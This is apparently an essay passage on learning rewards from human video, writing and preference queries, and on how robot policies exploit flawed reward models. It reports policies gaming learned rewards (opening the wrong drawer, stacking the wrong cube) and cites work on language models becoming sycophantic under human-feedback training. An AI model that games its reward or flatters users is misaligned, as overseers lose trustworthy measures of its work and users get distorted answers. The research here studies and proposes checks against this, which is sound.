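The usual response to an ambiguous reward, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), is to add assumptions until only one reward fits the behaviour. This can work very well if the assumptions hold. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes a standard form of noisy choice and shows that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates, then determines the reward up to a constant. That assumption excludes the reversed planner from the start.

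An observer doesn't have to assume that people choose rationally. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of somebody who has to pass a hole to reach either of two prizes. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever prize is bigger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the bigger prize. An observer who knows the person is optimistic can therefore learn more about their preferences from this mistake than from the rational choice.

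Inferred preferences are only as reliable as the assumptions used to infer them. Cao and colleagues' method requires the same reward in both environments, which is reasonable for one woman in two kitchens but not for two strangers. Learning what beginners want requires different assumptions than learning what experts want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers learners whose average loss from bad choices becomes negligible over time. In general, watching them reveals only which action they prefer in each situation. It doesn't show whether they consider the alternatives nearly as good or terrible, unless the observer also assumes something like noisy rationality.

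### Learning people's biases

A researcher can look for a bias, rather than assume one, in tasks where the goal is already known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a server who presumably wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With the reward fixed and some reasonable restrictions, a researcher can infer the server's beliefs about their chances from their choices. Without these assumptions, behaviour alone does not separate beliefs from preferences.

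In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well a neural network could learn a demonstrator's biases by learning to imitate how the demonstrator planned. Learning the planner could give a better estimate of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. They concluded that for the foreseeable future agents would need a mixture of data and known facts about human bias.

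A better network might remove that loss, but researchers would still have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes at home as in the test. Someone who misjudges a serve may still judge tea well. Someone must also supply the known reward, which can be wrong even in sport, such as when a parent lets a child win.

### Reasons in writing

A written reason, such as a diary entry saying that coffee keeps the tea drinker awake, does not by itself settle what the tea drinker wants. Writing is behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies: for any reward function, some planner explains the diary as well as the walk. The reader has to assume that people mostly mean what they write, which is a much weaker assumption than that they choose well. This assumption allows a learner to reject the reversed pair without modelling every human bias, though it fails in recognisable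 cases, such as adverts and polite letters.

Text also contains the judgements that people use to interpret one another. When a novelist writes that Bob keeps smoking although he longs to stop, readers know what she means. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about each other's preferences and lapses, and argue that they must therefore share what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, which they could not have learned from observation alone. A language model trained on enough prose can learn to apply these assumptions, so it would probably interpret the tea clip as most people do. This is the best reply to the identifiability argument, because the missing assumptions are in the archive itself.

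The record contains more than one set of human judgements about behaviour and values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which the order of the questions changed people's accounts of their own values. A developer therefore has to choose whose judgements to use. Steinhardt and Evans mention the possibility of giving more weight to decisions that people made after reflection, advice or a trial period. Prose often records such deliberation, but they acknowledge that turning the idea into a safe, practical algorithm is still hard.

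### Asking

A small amount of direct feedback can settle questions that years of footage leave open. The observer who initially thought β was equally likely to be 1 or −1 learned nothing about the drink from one walk. If the tea drinker now says that they wanted tea, and such answers are right 90% of the time whatever β is, the probability of tea rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that the person chooses sensibly also rises, from 0.39 to 0.66, which makes the next clip of them easier to interpret.

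*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that shows a person two possible movements and asks which they prefer. The robot chooses movements that differ mainly in the features its reward leaves unsettled. Demonstrations of carrying coffee might show how upright to hold the cup but not how far to keep it from a laptop, so the robot would vary the distance. The method gives each feature its own β for each question, and a β of 0 means the person ignored that feature. The robot has to assume these values in advance, so if the person was judging the speed instead, it will draw the wrong conclusion about the laptop.

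*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that comparisons identify only differences in reward, and only for the kinds of outcome that people compared. The learned reward also depends on how the developer combines different people's answers. If one flatmate wants cups kept away from the laptop and the other wants coffee within reach, asking more questions will clarify what each wants but not whose wish should take priority.

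## What happens when an agent optimises these rewards

Asking people questions can narrow down what they want, but a reward model will still make mistakes, and a learning agent tends to find them. Suppose a model wrongly gives full marks to one failed attempt in a thousand, which makes it look almost perfect on ordinary recordings. If a robot that succeeds once in 10,000 tries practises with this reward, about ten failures and one success will get full marks in its first 10,000 attempts, so training will mostly reinforce failure.

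As the agent repeats whatever scored well, it also reaches situations that the training data never showed, and video of people is a poor guide to these. Verghese and Atkeson note that large collections of human video generally contain only successes, so a reward that relies on the wrong features may give a high score to an attempt that looks right but achieves nothing. If the hand pulls and the door opens in every one of a thousand clips of people opening microwaves, a model trained on them has no evidence about whether to reward the pull or the open door.

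### Four tests on real robots

Liang and colleagues accompanied their survey with a benchmark for cases where such cues diverge. It has 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, including failures that arose naturally, and covers 52 tasks, five types of robot and up to three cameras. Annotators marked when the robot completed or undid each part of a task, and a program turned these marks into a score that falls when the robot undoes progress. The researchers then tested 27 evaluators, mostly specialised reward models but also seven general-purpose vision-language models.

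| Test | Example | What a good evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot wipes the table with an empty gripper | Scores it below a wipe that removes the stain |
| Broken instruction | The robot puts an object in the wrong place | Scores it below a correct placement |
| Achievement later lost | The robot knocks over the shelf it was filling with books | Lowers the score |
| Decisive view hidden | The camera doesn't show the result | Reports that it cannot tell |

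The best evaluators were good at judging whole attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, gave the most complete attempt at a task the highest final score 85% of the time, against 44% for a random choice. When Liang and colleagues kept only the 10% of attempts that Robometer scored highest, all of them were full successes, compared with 47% of a random selection.

Judging progress from moment to moment was much harder. The second column of the table below gives the share of 34 failed attempts from the first two tests that scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task. The third and fourth columns cover 17,381 one-second steps in which the true score changed. The true score fell in about 10% of these steps.

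| Evaluator | Failures scored like successes | Setbacks noticed | Reported setbacks that were real | Agreement with frame order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 6% | 24% | 74% | 0.90 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% | 47% | 17% | 0.92 |
| Robometer | 9% | 26% | 18% | 0.83 |
| RoboReward | – | 4% | 21% | 0.81 |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% | 27% | 28% | 0.70 |
| VLAC-8B | 72% | 29% | 12% | 0.41 |
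| TOPReward | 56% | 50% | 11% | 0.38 |

TOPReward detected half the setbacks only because it flagged so many, and its flags were correct about as often as random ones would be. GPT-6.1 Sol rarely raised a false alarm but missed three-quarters of setbacks. When given only two neighbouring frames at a time, it detected 36% of setbacks, but only a third of those it flagged were real.

Wrong destinations were the hardest setbacks to detect. The general-purpose models detected at most 6% of these 54 setbacks when given the whole video, and at most 35% when given pairs of frames. They are harder to recognise than a dropped cup because a cup set down neatly on the wrong shelf looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction. Some models did better with lost achievements. Robometer detected 55% of these and RoboReward none, although all 66 examples come from just seven attempts.

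Hiding the decisive camera view made nearly every evaluator worse, and none had an output for insufficient evidence. Most of the models that compared pairs of frames indicated progress even when the camera showed nothing relevant. Extra cameras helped the models that had separate inputs for them.

None of the 27 evaluators learned its reward from human video alone. VIP, the best-known reward of that kind, was not among them. VLAC-8B and Large Reward Models learned from a mixture of human and robot video, and both gave success-level scores to more than half of the 34 failures. But Robometer, whose training data also includes some human video, gave such scores to only 9%. Most of the other specialised models learned from robot recordings, while TOPReward and the general-purpose models had no training as reward models. The evaluators differ in too many ways for the benchmark to show whether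 human video helps or harms.

### Rewarding the clock

The last column of the table shows how closely each evaluator's scores follow the order of the frames in successful recordings, a common test of progress rewards. Liang and colleagues included a control that measures only elapsed time and doesn't use the video. It scores a perfect 1.00 but misses every setback. RoboReward also scores fairly well, at 0.81, but detected only one setback in 25. Achievement usually increases with time, so a test on successful recordings can't show which of the two a model measures.

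The same test penalises accurate predictions on recordings with setbacks. Suppose a robot drops something before the fourth of five frames, so its true progress is 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 1. A model that predicts these values exactly gets a rank correlation with time of 0.7, while a model that just outputs elapsed time gets 1. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore compare predictions with a target that falls during mistakes.

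The dataset contains 3,156 recorded episodes of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. In 263 of these, the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping an object, and then recovers. Annotators marked the mistakes frame by frame. During a mistake, the progress target usually falls as fast as it had been rising, so if it stands at 0.40 and was rising by 0.01 a frame, a ten-frame mistake lowers it to 0.30. This rule is crude because the target falls when the gripper closes on empty air, which undoes no progress, just as it does when the robot drops a bottle.

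The REMORA model estimates progress on tasks where scenes look alike at different stages. For example, a bottle in the robot's gripper may or may not have been scanned already. If the two plausible progress values are 0.3 and 0.7, their average of 0.5 is wrong in either case. REMORA keeps a memory of earlier frames, assigns a probability to each level of progress, and picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, its average error was 0.033, compared with 0.060 when it reported the median of the same distribution.

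SARM, an existing model trained on the same targets, had an average error of 0.035 on the bottles and ordered the frames slightly better. REMORA's advantage was clearer on parcels (0.011 against 0.018), but only one of the 196 parcel recordings in the test contained a mistake. Every episode in the collection also ends in success, so the training data contain no unrepaired failures. Wang and colleagues did not train a robot with either model's scores.

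### Behaviour that people reject

People care about how a robot does a task as well as whether it finishes. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with human ratings of real robot attempts from RoboArena, which also supplied part of RoboReward's test. It measured how often each model agreed with the human evaluator on which of two attempts at a task was better. Guessing would give an agreement rate of 0.5.

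The models agreed with people 72% to 77% of the time on picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time on using tools. Agreement on reorienting objects and pouring was in the low or middle sixties. In one of the researchers' own recordings, the robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave it high rewards. In another recording, nuts spilled outside the plate while two of the models kept raising their scores.

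Tian and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of failures in training data. Robot laboratories mostly collect expert demonstrations and discard the rest, and real failures take time and sometimes damage equipment. Tian and colleagues also point out that limited sensory input doesn't explain the problem, because the human evaluators could judge the attempts without feeling the forces involved.

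### The wrong drawer

A flawed evaluator can still be useful for choosing among finished recordings, but training a policy on it is a much harder test. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on a fixed reward and used the simulator to check what they actually did. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the upper one stood partly open. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Each training run then gave it 5,040 practice attempts.

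| Source of the reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Luo and colleagues also ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials of each kind of policy. Training with Robometer raised success from 10.8% to 17.5%, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Anyone who looked only at the success rate would miss those failures and conclude that the training had worked. Training with the simulator's measure instead gave 20.0% success and 10.0% wrong-drawer failures.

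The formula behind the implicit reward explains why both outcomes rise. With β again as the price of drifting from the starting policy, it gives

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × average of exp(reward / β) over attempts with that outcome

When training is gentle (β is large), an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, only slightly above the 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. Its average over all attempts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt received its group's average reward and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%.

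The same numbers explain how Robometer passed the usual accuracy test. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. But only 17% of failures were of that kind, and Robometer was right about 91% of the time on the rest:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85

Stronger optimisation can also reduce success. In a more restricted experiment, the arm could choose only among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers that shaped its movements. With one of the two training algorithms, it settled on the sequences that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-drawer failures became the main kind of failure, and success fell.

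That experiment also included LIV, a reward that some of VIP's developers trained on human kitchen video. Wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 training runs, and those 11 included both LIV and Robometer runs. So the problem affects at least one reward learned from video of people, although the main experiments used models trained mostly on robots.

The damage depends on which behaviours compete during training. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube nearby. Its starting policy chose a cube by position, so correct and wrong stacks competed directly, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one of the positions. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would make things worse only when the wrong cube was in that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two they tested.

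### Knowing values and acting on them

Nobody disputes which drawer the instruction meant, so Robometer's mistake did not involve subtle values. A language model could easily explain it. People have long disagreed about whether that should make them less worried about AI.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. When the user asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, the building explodes and flings her out. A safe wish would have to include everything else he cares about, which is too much to write down.

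In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 counts against this worry. Anyone can describe the explosion to GPT-4 and learn that it was not what the user wanted. His argument goes beyond the claim that machines understand human values, since a machine could understand them and still lie about them or keep quiet. He argued that GPT-4 gives people a way of scoring outcomes that they can question, test and, in principle, connect to an agent as its objective. He concluded that one part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI's writings suggested, and that people who had stressed that part should become somewhat more hopeful. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that the whole problem was solved.

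Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always been talking about getting values into an AI's preferences rather than its model of the world. He argued that any sufficiently capable AI will learn what people want because this helps it predict them, so a pessimist would also expect AI systems to have this knowledge. He compared it to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful but are no reason to expect the machine to work. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had made a similar point ten years earlier in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), before GPT-4 existed.

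Barnett seems right on the narrower point that researchers no longer have to write out what counts as a good answer or a finished task. Wen and colleagues even obtained useful judgements of helpfulness from a model that had no human feedback. But his argument also depends on the scoring function staying accurate when an agent searches for high scores, and the drawer experiment shows how a function can do well on ordinary cases but become inaccurate when an agent optimises it. Language models can have the same problem. Luo and colleagues cite Shapira and colleagues (2026), who use the same formula to explain how training on human feedback makes language models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

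A defender of Barnett could answer that Robometer is a small model with poor visual perception, and that a better model would make fewer mistakes for an agent to exploit. GPT-6.1 Sol's results support this on whole attempts but not on wrong destinations. Nobody in these studies trained a robot on GPT-6.1 Sol's scores.

Yudkowsky's central claim is harder to test because it concerns systems far more capable than today's. Tice and colleagues' experiment with documents about well-behaved AI systems shows that pretraining text can shape how a model behaves as well as what it knows. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the models were small and good answers in a test don't establish what a much more capable system would pursue. With a reward learned from video and prose, researchers still have to check separately whether the reward is right about the outcomes an agent will find and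 whether the trained agent pursues what the reward was meant to measure.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Tian and colleagues tested whether examples of failure would help GVL, which scores videos by prompting a general model. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference, but adding video of real failures raised its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. For pouring and tool use, GVL also needed a score for each moment of a failed attempt, for a gain of about 10%. The researchers produced these scores by querying GVL ten times and keeping a set of scores that agreed with the human's choice. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may be smaller on tasks whose failures nobody has seen yet.

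One objection is that general models have already seen plenty of accidents on the web, but Tian and colleagues answer that such footage rarely shows robots or comes with people's judgements of what the robot did wrong. Another is that a model could report its uncertainty instead, but they reply that a model trained only on successes can hardly learn how often it wrongly approves a failure.

The training data also has to include the right kind of failure. VLAC-Cut learned from robot recordings with failures and recoveries, and it detected setbacks better overall than any other specialised model limited to one camera, but it still scored half of the 34 failed attempts like successes. RoboReward's training data included artificial failures, yet the model gave opening the wrong drawer the same average score as opening the right one, 0.95. Luo and colleagues recommend training on recordings of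 the same action applied to another object in the scene. Compilations of "fail" videos are unlikely to contain many of these, because people choose the clips for being funny.

Another approach is to update the reward while the agent trains, so that the data includes the situations the agent reaches. A user can keep correcting the reward, as Leike and colleagues proposed. Ayalew and colleagues' push-back doesn't need a user, but it had mixed results. It lowers the scores of all the agent's attempts, so it would lower the score for the right drawer as well as the wrong one. Luo and colleagues kept their rewards fixed.

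One tested correction needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. An arm that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have done nothing. With this reward, success at stacking rose from 19% to 82% in the arrangement that had gone wrong, and wrong stacks vanished. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures were 10.8%, compared with 24.2% under the ordinary Robometer reward. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward if any other object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. The correction requires training in a simulator. It also relies on instructions to name the objects that should move, which some, such as "tidy the kitchen", don't do.

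People can also check a reward before training starts. Luo and colleagues run the starting policy, sort its attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and compare the average reward of each group. If wrong-object failures score above the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. This prediction was correct in all nine of their main studies, and in seven they made it before training. The check used between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video where there is no simulator.

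During training, a reward model can help decide when a robot should request human help. Liang and colleagues mention Reward-DAgger, which uses Robometer for this. People then don't have to watch everything, but if Robometer gives a high score to opening the wrong drawer, the robot may never request help. The check before training avoids this problem because a person looks at the attempts whatever their score. It can still miss failures that appear only after the policy has changed, and people can count only the types of failure they have thought of.
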